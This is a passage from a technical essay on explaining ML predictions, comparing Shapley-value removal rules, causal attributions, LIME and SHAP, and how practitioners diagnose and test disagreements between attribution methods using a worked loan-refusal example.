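If the model doesn't use the first input, β₁ is 0 and that input's attribution is ρβ₂x₁/2. In the postcode example, if we code both inputs as 1 or −1, β₂ is 1/2 and ρ is 1. The formula then gives the postcode 1/4, as before. If the correlation were 0.5, the postcode would get 1/8.

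Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal mistakes correlation for causation because, with two inputs, its Shapley values average two causal accounts, one in which the payment record determines the postcode and one in which the postcode determines the payment record. This argument seems insufficient. With two inputs, every Shapley value is an average over two orders, whatever the value function, and the mistake occurs only if someone interprets the values causally.

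### The argument for conditional removal

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead want v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the values in S. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that the applicant lives in area A can be certain that the model refused her, so v should be 1.

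The other main argument, which critics raised against QII, is that marginal removal runs the model on unrealistic cases. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog". If we remove pixels by blackening them, this tendency could strongly affect the explanation for a picture of a real dog.

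We can work out how much such cases matter for the postcode example. Marginal removal runs the model on two kinds of applicant who never occur. Let a be the output for someone in area B with a missed payment, and b the output for someone in area A without one. The Shapley values are then

- missed payment: (1 + a − b)/4
- postcode: (1 − a + b)/4

The lender's model has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 1/2 and 0. A model that uses only the postcode has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 0 and 1/2. The two models have identical outputs for every real applicant, so conditional removal gives each input 1/4 in both models. If the model outputs an unbounded score, a could be 3 with b still 0. The values would then be 1 and −1/2, though the outputs for real applicants would be unchanged.

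Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that marginal removal can hide a model's dependence on sex. They trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. The overall attribution to sex fell to zero with marginal removal, but the two networks' attributions were similar with conditional removal.

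Frye and colleagues count this as a failure of marginal removal. But QII's zeros for gender had the same limit, because they measured only whether the model used the gender column, not whether men and women got similar results. Comparing the predictions for men and women checks that more directly than either kind of attribution.

Frye and colleagues' test on simulated outliers is harder to dismiss. Each case had 20 inputs, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five inputs read the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every case correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if those five inputs got the five largest attributions. Marginal removal failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional removal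 failed far less often. Mixing inputs from a case whose hidden value is 0 with inputs from one whose hidden value is 1 creates a new outlier, so marginal removal had no clean background for comparison. The definition of conditional removal did not guarantee this result, but the test suits that method because the outliers break a correlation between inputs.

### What conditional removal costs

Conditional removal requires estimating, for every coalition, how the missing inputs are distributed given the ones we keep. If we use only exact matches in the data, we soon run out of matches. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when each of a person's values is unique in the dataset, fixing any one input leaves only that person. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every input an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would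 make all ten attributions identical, even for the seven inputs the model doesn't use.

Researchers can accept near matches, assume the data follow a distribution such as the normal, or train a second model to fill in the missing values. Each option adds assumptions unrelated to the model being explained. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that training a network to estimate the conditional averages is even harder than training the original model.

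Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions also depend on which columns we choose to explain. If the lender's file contained nine copies of the postcode, conditional removal would give the missed payment 1/20 instead of 1/4, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Marginal removal gives zero to copies the model doesn't read, so adding them doesn't change the other attributions. One reply to the objection, suggested by Aas and colleagues, is to report a single number for each group of dependent inputs. This works well for obvious copies, but someone still has to decide how strongly inputs must be correlated to count as a group.

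Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It makes marginal draws but discards those outside a region of realistic cases, Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ), X ∈ Z]

This prevents the model's strange behaviour on impossible cases from affecting the result, and Taufiq and colleagues found it much less sensitive to correlations than conditional removal. It can still credit inputs the model doesn't read. In the postcode example, the only realistic draws for someone in area A include a missed payment, so ManifoldShap again gives each input 1/4.

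*Threading the Needle* proposed an earlier compromise, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of each case so that unlikely cases count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. They construct a model that depends only on its first input, but whose output multiplied by the density depends only on the second, so the method gives the first input an attribution of zero.

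### Explaining the model or the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a catch-22, since marginal removal relies on unrealistic cases and conditional removal relies on extra modelling. Chen and colleagues reply that each is useful for a different purpose, because marginal removal is "true to the model" and conditional removal is "true to the data". Their loan and gene experiments, described earlier, illustrate the two purposes.

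Frye and colleagues also support the second half of this claim. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten inputs, and used the Shapley value to divide the gain in accuracy among the inputs. The resulting attributions agreed with those from conditional removal applied to the original forest. Conditional removal can therefore show which inputs carry information about the outcome, provided the model predicts it well.

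A researcher who wants credit to spread across correlated inputs can also change the model. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated inputs together. Marginal removal then spread the credit too, because the new model used more of the correlated genes. Changing the model avoids estimating conditional distributions, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

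The distinction between model and data seems right to me as a starting point, but it doesn't remove the problem of unrealistic cases.

An attribution that is true to the model has limited value if it mostly reflects outputs for people who couldn't exist. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models can reduce. A simple check is to count the impossible cases among the altered ones and see whether the ranking of inputs changes without them.

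### Adding causal knowledge

Neither kind of removal describes what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]

This looks like Janzing and colleagues' formula, but the intervention now happens in the world, so it can change the other inputs too. If living in area A causes missed payments, perhaps because bills arrive late there, moving someone to area A changes her payment record and therefore her result.

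Frye and two others had already proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use conditional removal but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The four approaches give these attributions in the postcode example, with the missed payment listed first and the postcode second.

| Relation between the inputs | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
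| Missed payments determine postcode | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Postcode determines missed payments | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A common cause determines both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Each affects the other | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Marginal and conditional removal each give the same answer in every row because they use no causal knowledge. Asymmetric values need only an order, which can be partial. Causal values also require us to know whether correlated inputs without an order share a cause or affect each other, a distinction asymmetric values can't make. If the postcode and payment record share a cause, changing the postcode wouldn't change the payment record, so the postcode gets no attribution.

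When the postcode determines missed payments, asymmetric values assign the whole refusal to the postcode. Heskes and colleagues suggest that this may suit a chain of events over time, since people tend to blame the root cause. But asymmetric values depend heavily on the assumed order. In their example, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. Without an assumed order, each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. Placing the first input before the second changes the attributions to 0 and 1/2, respectively, even if the first has no effect on the second.

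Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. Rozenfeld answers that a method without explicit causal knowledge relies on hidden assumptions instead. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to report the results under each plausible set of causal assumptions. Even then, the values describe effects on the model's output, not on whether the applicant will repay.

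Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, also ask how much a variable contributes beyond what it inherits from its own causes. A train that is late only because it waited for another late train contributes nothing in this sense, although an earlier arrival would still have helped its passengers. They argue that several notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons.

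### Which removal to use

The question that the attribution has to answer should settle the choice.

| Question | Removal |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model respond to? | Marginal |
| Why did this person get a different result from that one? | Single reference |
| Which inputs carry information about the output? | Conditional |
| How would changes in a person's circumstances affect the output? | Causal, with the assumed causes stated |

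If the inputs are nearly independent, marginal and conditional removal give similar results, and marginal removal is easier to compute. If the inputs are strongly correlated, it is worth calculating both, because a large conditional value with a marginal value of zero suggests that the model responds to something correlated with the input rather than to the input itself.

### Choosing the reference cases

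Marginal removal and single references also require choosing reference cases. Heskes and colleagues connect this choice to norm theory, a psychological account of how people explain an event by contrasting it with what they consider normal. What counts as normal depends on the context, so the data alone can't determine the reference.

The three-input loan model from the earlier sections shows how much the choice matters for the applicant who has all three problems.

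| Reference | Missed payment | Short history | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant with no problems | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Approved applicant with a short history | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The three kinds of approved applicant, equally common | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| All eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.375 |
| Refused applicant with only a missed payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

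The fourth row has the same proportions as the third because comparing her with a refused applicant gives every input an attribution of zero. Including refused applicants makes her attributions smaller but reveals nothing more about why she was refused. Approved applicants are the natural reference for explaining a refusal, while the whole population suits explaining why her result differs from the average.

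To help an applicant decide what to change, Sundararajan and Najmi recommend comparing her with a reference who shares the characteristics she can't change. Someone who can't lengthen her credit history quickly should look at the second row, which divides the refusal between the missed payment and high debt. An auditor checking for discrimination, however, must not match on the characteristic under investigation. If every reference case has the applicant's sex, for example, sex gets zero attribution even when the model relies on it.

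A set of real people is usually a better stand-in than one average person. The average of the eight applicants has half a missed payment, which the loan model was never meant to handle. For a linear model, the average person gives the same attributions as the whole set, but for other models it may not. The set also has to be large enough. With 100 applicants drawn at random from the eight kinds, the missed payment's attribution of 0.21 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

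Whoever produces the attribution should choose the reference before seeing the results and report it alongside them. If a second defensible reference changes which input ranks first, they should report the results for both.

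## Comparing the methods on the same prediction and tracing a disagreement

This table collects every method's explanation of the same loan refusal. In each row, we explain the decision itself (1 for refusal) and compare the applicant with an approved applicant who has none of the three problems. None of the calculations uses random sampling.

| Method | Missed payment | Short history | High debt | Sum |
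|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unary influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, unlimited width | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| LIME, width 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| QII with the Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

We have seen why unary influence is 0 and why QII and SHAP agree. LIME and SHAP rank the inputs in the same order but give them different numbers.

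### The Shapley value as an average of LIME's coefficients

In the LIME calculation, q was the share of the total weight that went to cases with a given input on. The coefficients were 1 − q² for the missed payment and q(1 − q) for each of the other two inputs. When q is close to 1, the fit depends mostly on cases that resemble the refused applicant, and when q is close to 0, it depends mostly on cases that resemble the approved one. Suppose we average the coefficients over all values of q from 0 to 1:

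- missed payment: ∫₀¹ (1 − q²) dq = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- short history: ∫₀¹ q(1 − q) dq = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

These are the Shapley values. The same thing happens with any model, provided that LIME keeps all the inputs, applies no penalty and takes the squared distance to be the number of inputs switched off. Each coefficient is then the average amount that input i adds to a coalition of the other inputs, where each of the others is on with probability q. A particular coalition S of the others has probability q^|S| (1 − q)^(n − |S| − 1), and averaging this over q gives

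∫₀¹ q^|S| (1 − q)^(n − |S| − 1) dq = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

which is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. LIME picks one neighbourhood, while the Shapley value averages over all of them.

LIME is limited to half of the range, with q between 1/2 (unlimited kernel width) and 1 (zero width), because its kernel never gives a distant case more weight than a close one. The Shapley value also covers the half nearer the approved applicant, where the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, the results we got by adding one problem at a time to that applicant. The missed payment's coefficient averages 5/12 over LIME's half and 11/12 over the other, while short history's averages 1/6 over both.

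KernelSHAP gets the same values from one regression because its kernel is a weighted sum of LIME kernels. If we scale each LIME kernel so its weights add up to 1, multiply it by 1/(q(1 − q)) and add up the results over q, we get KernelSHAP's weights, up to a constant factor. The multiplier grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, which is why the approved applicant and the refused applicant have infinite weight.

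### Different neighbourhoods and losses

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this way of comparing methods to eight of them. They show that each method finds the surrogate

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

This has the same form as LIME's formula, without the penalty for complexity. Here ξ is a random alteration of the case x₀, and ℓ is the loss on the altered case. All eight methods use linear surrogates for G and differ only in how they draw ξ and in the loss. These are three of the methods that need only black-box access:

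| Method | Altered cases |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | One input replaced at a time |
| LIME | All on/off combinations, with more weight near the explained case |
| KernelSHAP | All on/off combinations, with the Shapley kernel |

Occlusion is unary influence with a fixed replacement value. Four of the other methods use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, so they need access to the model's internals. The loss for these four methods compares the gradients of the model and the surrogate instead of their outputs.

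Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Each surrogate in G has a largest error over all inputs, and the best surrogate is the one for which that error is smallest. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the best surrogate's. For the loan model, the best linear surrogate has coefficients of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and it is wrong by 1/3 for five of the eight possible applicants. Every other linear surrogate is wrong by more than 1/3 for at least one applicant. The surrogate built from the Shapley values, for example, outputs 1/3 for an applicant with a short history, high debt and no missed payment, whom the model refuses.

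The theorem matters less in practice than its name suggests. Its proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from the explained case to the worst-fitting input, however far away that input is. The theorem doesn't show that two reasonable neighbourhoods will give different results.

If the model is linear, a surrogate can fit it everywhere. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's coefficients in this case. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion do so for yes-or-no inputs, but for continuous inputs they return each coefficient times the input's value, which Han and colleagues count against them. This seems too strict. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's risk score for every thousand dollars of debt, and she owes $30,000. The coefficient is 0.01, and her debt contributes 0.3 to her score compared with someone who has no debt. The two numbers have different uses, and someone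 who wants to divide up the score needs the contribution.

Much of the disagreement between methods may come from this difference in units. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from country data and explained 100 of its predictions. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion gave similar results to the two gradient methods that multiply the slope by the input's value. The two methods that report the slope without multiplying it resembled each other and differed from the rest.

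### Measuring agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers also asked the data scientists what they consider a disagreement between two explanations, and turned the answers into six measures.

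The interviewees looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, so the six measures ignore size. Here are two invented explanations of a loan refusal. A positive number counts towards refusal.

| Input | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| High debt | +0.3 | +0.2 |
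| Short history | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Income | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first four measures compare the k inputs with the largest absolute attributions, with k = 3 in this example. The last two compare any set of inputs the user chooses, and here we use all four inputs.

| Measure | Definition | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both at the same position | 1/3 |
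| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both at the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 |

The lists have a high rank correlation, 0.8, but disagree about whether the missed payment counted for or against the refusal. One interviewee described the same conflict over a bankruptcy in a real loan denial. The measures can also miss differences in size. For our applicant, LIME at a width of 0.95 and SHAP agree completely on order and sign, but one gives the missed payment 0.44 and the other 0.67.

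Feature agreement should be compared with the level expected by chance. If k is five and there are seven inputs, any two lists must share at least three of their top five, and two random lists share 71% on average. Krishna and colleagues used this k and number of inputs for one of their datasets and treated anything below 75% as a real disagreement, so the average agreement between random lists would fall just short of their threshold.

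### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with records of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with records of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were a set of news sentences and a set of photographs.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs. Their average rank correlation was 0.90, and 82% of the top regions had the same rank and sign under both methods. The regions came from maps that outline the objects in each picture.

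Agreement was much weaker on text, where the inputs were the words of a sentence. LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11. Because KernelSHAP's five correlations add up to about 0.57, its correlation with LIME could exceed that only if its correlation with some other method was negative.

Krishna and colleagues didn't aim to explain such differences. Sampling may have contributed, because they used 500 altered copies of each sentence, or about 11 per word, but they report that using more copies hardly changed the attributions.

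For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different methods are more likely to produce different false explanations. But the methods can disagree without any being wrong, because a complex model, unlike a linear one, doesn't behave the same way in every neighbourhood, even after accounting for differences in units.

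### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. About half of the participants were academics, and 12 had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, in 7%.

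About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were better for tables.

Intuition is a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations, because people often use attributions to find out whether a model does something unexpected. For example, the husky and wolf classifier relied on snow, so someone who preferred the explanation that highlighted the animal would have picked the misleading one. General theory isn't much better unless it bears on the user's question. SHAP's axioms, for instance, don't show that a user wants to divide up the whole difference between the model's output and a reference value.

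Krishna and colleagues also asked how people handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements and explained what they did, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method and two used some other measure, such as how closely an explanation matches the model. The paper's summary says 86% of participants used rules of thumb or were unsure, but this is 12 of those 14 people, not of all 25. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited through groups interested in explainable machine learning, so the participants probably know more about these methods than most users do.

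### When changing the input's form changes the explanation

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this on the Adult income data. Patel trained a random forest and kept it fixed, then rounded each person's age to the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the forest. The tests used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with about equal numbers of people in each. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with and without the rounding.

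Patel also repeated each method on the original ages with different random seeds to measure how much its attributions vary between runs, and called this variation the noise floor. The table shows the median change in age's attribution after rounding, divided by the method's noise floor.

| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
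| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than its noise floor in all six cases, but LIME's did only with three bins. A LIME user who compared single runs from before and after the rounding couldn't have distinguished most of these effects from noise. Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, so a ratio below 1 indicates a small effect rather than none.

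Patel proves that rounding changes what KernelSHAP explains, so the change in its results does not by itself show that it is the less reliable method. KernelSHAP builds its altered cases by mixing the explained person's values with those of reference people. Rounding the ages after mixing gives the same cases as rounding them before, so KernelSHAP in effect explains a person with a rounded age against reference people with rounded ages. With three bins of equal width, a 38-year-old becomes 29, so the contribution of age should change.

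LIME's numbers in this experiment were slopes, because Patel turned off the package's own binning. Patel suggests this may explain the difference. Rounding turns a smooth relationship with age into a staircase, but a straight line fitted across several steps has about the same slope as before. Another possible reason is that SHAP values must add up to the change in the model's output, while a slope can stay the same when the output shifts. Consistent with this, the change in age's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the predicted probability, compared with about 0.10 for LIME.

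Patel also suggests that LIME's noise might hide an effect as large as SHAP's. This seems less likely, because using the same random draws removes much of the noise from the comparison, and any remaining noise would tend to make the measured changes larger.

Whether these changes matter depends on how someone uses the numbers. In every condition, the typical person's top three inputs stayed the same, and the median rank correlation between the lists before and after rounding was at least 0.979. The largest median change in age's SHAP value was about two percentage points of predicted probability. The forest's decision changed for at most 5.8% of people, but for 45% to 94%, the SHAP value changed by well more than the noise while the decision stayed the same. Checking that a model still makes the same decisions therefore doesn't show that its explanations are the same. These results come from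 one input, one dataset and one type of model, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

### A diagnostic order

Sarpong and Commey propose investigating disagreements by checking the output and inputs first, then the removal rule and reference, and then sampling error. The list below splits these checks into separate steps and adds the kernel and aggregation at the end. It assumes that both explanations are of the same trained model, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

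1. **Output scale.** Check whether both lists explain the decision, the probability or the log odds. If all the signs are reversed, one list may explain refusal and the other approval.
2. **Input units.** Check that both lists use the same columns and bins, and that both report slopes or both report contributions. If Patel had let the methods treat every category in the Adult data as a separate input, occupation alone would have had 15 attributions.
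3. **Reference.** Use the same person or the same set of people.
4. **Removal.** Use marginal removal for both or conditional removal for both, and draw the replaced inputs together in both or separately in both.
5. **Samples.** Repeat each method with several seeds, and compare it with a run that uses many more samples. A difference between two methods needs no further explanation if it is no larger than the differences between runs of the same method.
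6. **Kernel or aggregation.** Compare LIME's width, penalty and limit on the number of inputs with the other method's weights, or compare the Shapley value with whatever average the other method uses.

Sampling comes fifth because the earlier choices determine what the methods estimate. Drawing more samples before settling those choices only gives more precise estimates of different quantities.

Suppose two analysts explain our applicant's refusal. Analyst A calculates SHAP values for the log odds of default, using an approved applicant with a short history as the reference. Analyst B applies LIME to the decision, using an unlimited kernel width and a reference with none of the three problems. The table lists their attributions in the order missed payment, short history, high debt.

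| Stage | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 2, 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| A explains the decision too | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| A uses B's reference | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| B's surrogate must match the model for both applicants | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |

The other checks change nothing, because the inputs are yes-or-no values, both analysts use a single reference and both run all eight combinations. Explaining the same output makes the lists look less alike at first, since A no longer ranks the missed payment above high debt. A correct step can make the lists differ more, so the analysts shouldn't stop as soon as their lists match.

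### What a remaining disagreement means

If the first five checks leave only the kernel or the aggregation as possible causes, the disagreement shows that the inputs interact. If each input added its own fixed amount to every coalition, LIME without a penalty would return that amount at every kernel width, as would unary influence, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value. In the loan model, the missed payment adds 1 when the applicant has no other problem and nothing when she has both other problems, so LIME's coefficient for it changes with the kernel width.

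Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. This is good advice when the choices are unknown or several differ at once, but it goes too far when we deliberately change a single choice. Comparing LIME at two widths, for example, lets us see the interaction in the loan model because the neighbourhoods differ.

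Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods have a lot in common. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on the German Credit data and finds similar patterns for inputs such as the loan's duration and amount. It treats this as evidence that the patterns aren't an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that they are correct. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement with each other mostly confirms that the estimates are accurate. Their agreement with LIME is more informative.

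### Averaging the explanations

Averaging the lists works when the disagreement is between repeated runs of one method with the same settings, because the runs estimate the same values and their random errors partly cancel. Averaging four runs halves the standard error, as does one run with four times as many samples.

The methods estimate different quantities, so averaging their results does not bring us closer to a single correct value. If we average all five rows of the table at the start of this section, the missed payment gets 0.50. If we leave out SHAP, it gets 0.46, even though the SHAP row duplicates the QII row. The averages depend on how many versions of each method we include, and they no longer add up to the difference between the two applicants' outputs.

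*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* sets out criteria for a good explanation and builds combined explanations that are simpler or change less when the input changes slightly. These properties can be useful, but they don't ensure that an explanation addresses the right question.

Averaging also discards information about interactions. Suppose a second loan model adds 2/3 to the score for a missed payment, 1/6 for a short history and 1/6 for high debt. SHAP gives our applicant the same attributions under both models. Clearing the missed payment would reduce her score in the second model from 1 to 1/3, but it wouldn't change the first model's refusal. Running LIME at two widths distinguishes the models, because the missed payment's coefficient stays at 2/3 in the second model and falls from 0.75 to 0.44 in the first.

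*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a complex model unless we can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Averaging several lists still produces a single list, so the applicant would learn more about whether fixing one problem is likely to be enough from seeing LIME's results at two or more widths, or the Shapley value alongside unary influence.

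## Testing attributions against known answers

When two methods disagree, we can choose between them by testing both on a case where we already know the correct attribution, but such cases are rare. Even when we know a model completely, we usually can't tell what the numbers should be. We know the loan model's output for all eight possible applicants, yet the missed payment can score 0, 0.44, 0.67 or 0.75, and each is a correct answer to some question. Sarpong and Commey therefore think that "Which of these two explanations is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question.

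The correct attribution is less open to dispute in some cases. If we want to know which inputs the model uses, an input it never reads should get zero. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each input and we have agreed on a reference, each input should get its own contribution relative to that reference.

Researchers often create data in which they know which inputs determine the outcome, but they still don't know which inputs a trained model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. The two can differ when inputs are correlated, as in the postcode example, where a model that uses only the postcode fits the data as well as one that uses only the payment record. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that,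 in this kind of situation, no ranking can be faithful to every such model, stay the same across all of them and still put one input above the other. Because the data don't determine which inputs a trained model uses, *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only if the researchers also build the model by hand.

### Models whose inputs are known

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in 2016 on text classifiers that used at most ten words from any document. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words.

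This was a useful first check, since a method that can't find the inputs used by a simple model is unlikely to find those used by a complicated one. But a list of words could pass even if their order or signs were wrong. The test also suited LIME, which removes words by deleting them, because deleting a word the classifier ignores never changes the output. SHAP with marginal removal has the same advantage. Conditional removal would fail, because it gives credit to unused words that tend to occur with used ones.

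Two recent benchmarks compare LIME and SHAP on synthetic data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trained a neural network on datasets with 5,000 cases, 20 inputs and three classes, and repeated everything with four random seeds. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) used datasets with 1,000 cases and four inputs. The table shows one correctness score from each benchmark. Higher scores are better, but they aren't comparable between benchmarks.

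| Benchmark | Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGOP-IxG* | First | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| | Second | 0.358 | 0.511 |
| | Third | 0.230 | 0.466 |
| *Explanations Go Linear* | First | 0.993 | 0.223 |
| | Second | 0.000 | 0.315 |
| | Third | 0.259 | 0.142 |

Each method scores higher on three of the six datasets, and LIME's score ranges from almost perfect to zero within one benchmark. These results give little reason to prefer either method, partly because of how the benchmarks define a correct answer.

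*AGOP-IxG* calculates its known answers from the function that generated the data, although the network may have learned something else. For its non-linear datasets, the answer is each input's value times the function's gradient, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the function is x₁² + 4x₂, the case is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the reference is zero for both. Each input then contributes 4 to the output, and SHAP gives each half the credit. The gradient formula gives 8 and 4, or shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so even an exact SHAP calculation would count as wrong. The paper's own method is a version of input times gradient, which gives it an advantage in this test.

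The datasets in *Explanations Go Linear* came with only a ranking of the inputs. The paper turned the rankings into numbers, such as 4, 2, 1 and 0, but other numbers would have fitted the same rankings. It also used the same numbers as the correct answer for every case in a dataset. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) objects to evaluations of this kind, because a local explanation should be able to change from case to case.

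Other studies avoid the problem by measuring something easier than correctness, such as consistency across repeated runs. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP, but a method can produce consistent lists that are incorrect.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE, which measures how well the top-ranked inputs predict the model's output. They show that it can detect "fairwashing", the use of misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair. However, AXE rewards inputs that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. In the postcode example, the postcode alone predicts every decision of a model that uses only the payment record, so a list that ranked the postcode first would get a perfect score. AXE therefore suits conditional removal better than marginal removal.

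### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test doesn't need a known answer either. It replaces the inputs one after another, from the highest-ranked down, and measures how quickly the output changes. A faster change is supposed to indicate a better ranking. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that researchers widely apply such tests to SHAP and LIME, but warns that the tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

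The loan refusal shows one limitation. We replace the refused applicant's values with those of the approved applicant who has none of the three problems.

| Order of deletion | Output after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, history, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History, payment, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History, debt, payment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A list that ranks short history above the missed payment does as well as SHAP's list. If we instead start from the approved applicant and add the problems in ranked order, SHAP's list does better, because adding the missed payment immediately causes a refusal.

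The result also depends on the removal rule. Suppose a model reads only the payment record, and the applicant from area A has missed a payment. If we replace her payment record with a random one, the chance of refusal falls to 1/2, while replacing her postcode changes nothing. This agrees with marginal removal, which gives all the credit to the payment record. If we instead draw the new payment record from people in area A, she is still refused, because everyone there has missed a payment. Removing either input alone then has no effect, which agrees with the equal credit conditional removal gives them.

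Some researchers retrain the model after deleting inputs, which avoids running it on unrealistic cases. But the retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. If we delete the payment record and retrain, the new model can use the postcode and remain perfectly accurate. We might then conclude that the payment record didn't matter, although the original model used nothing else.

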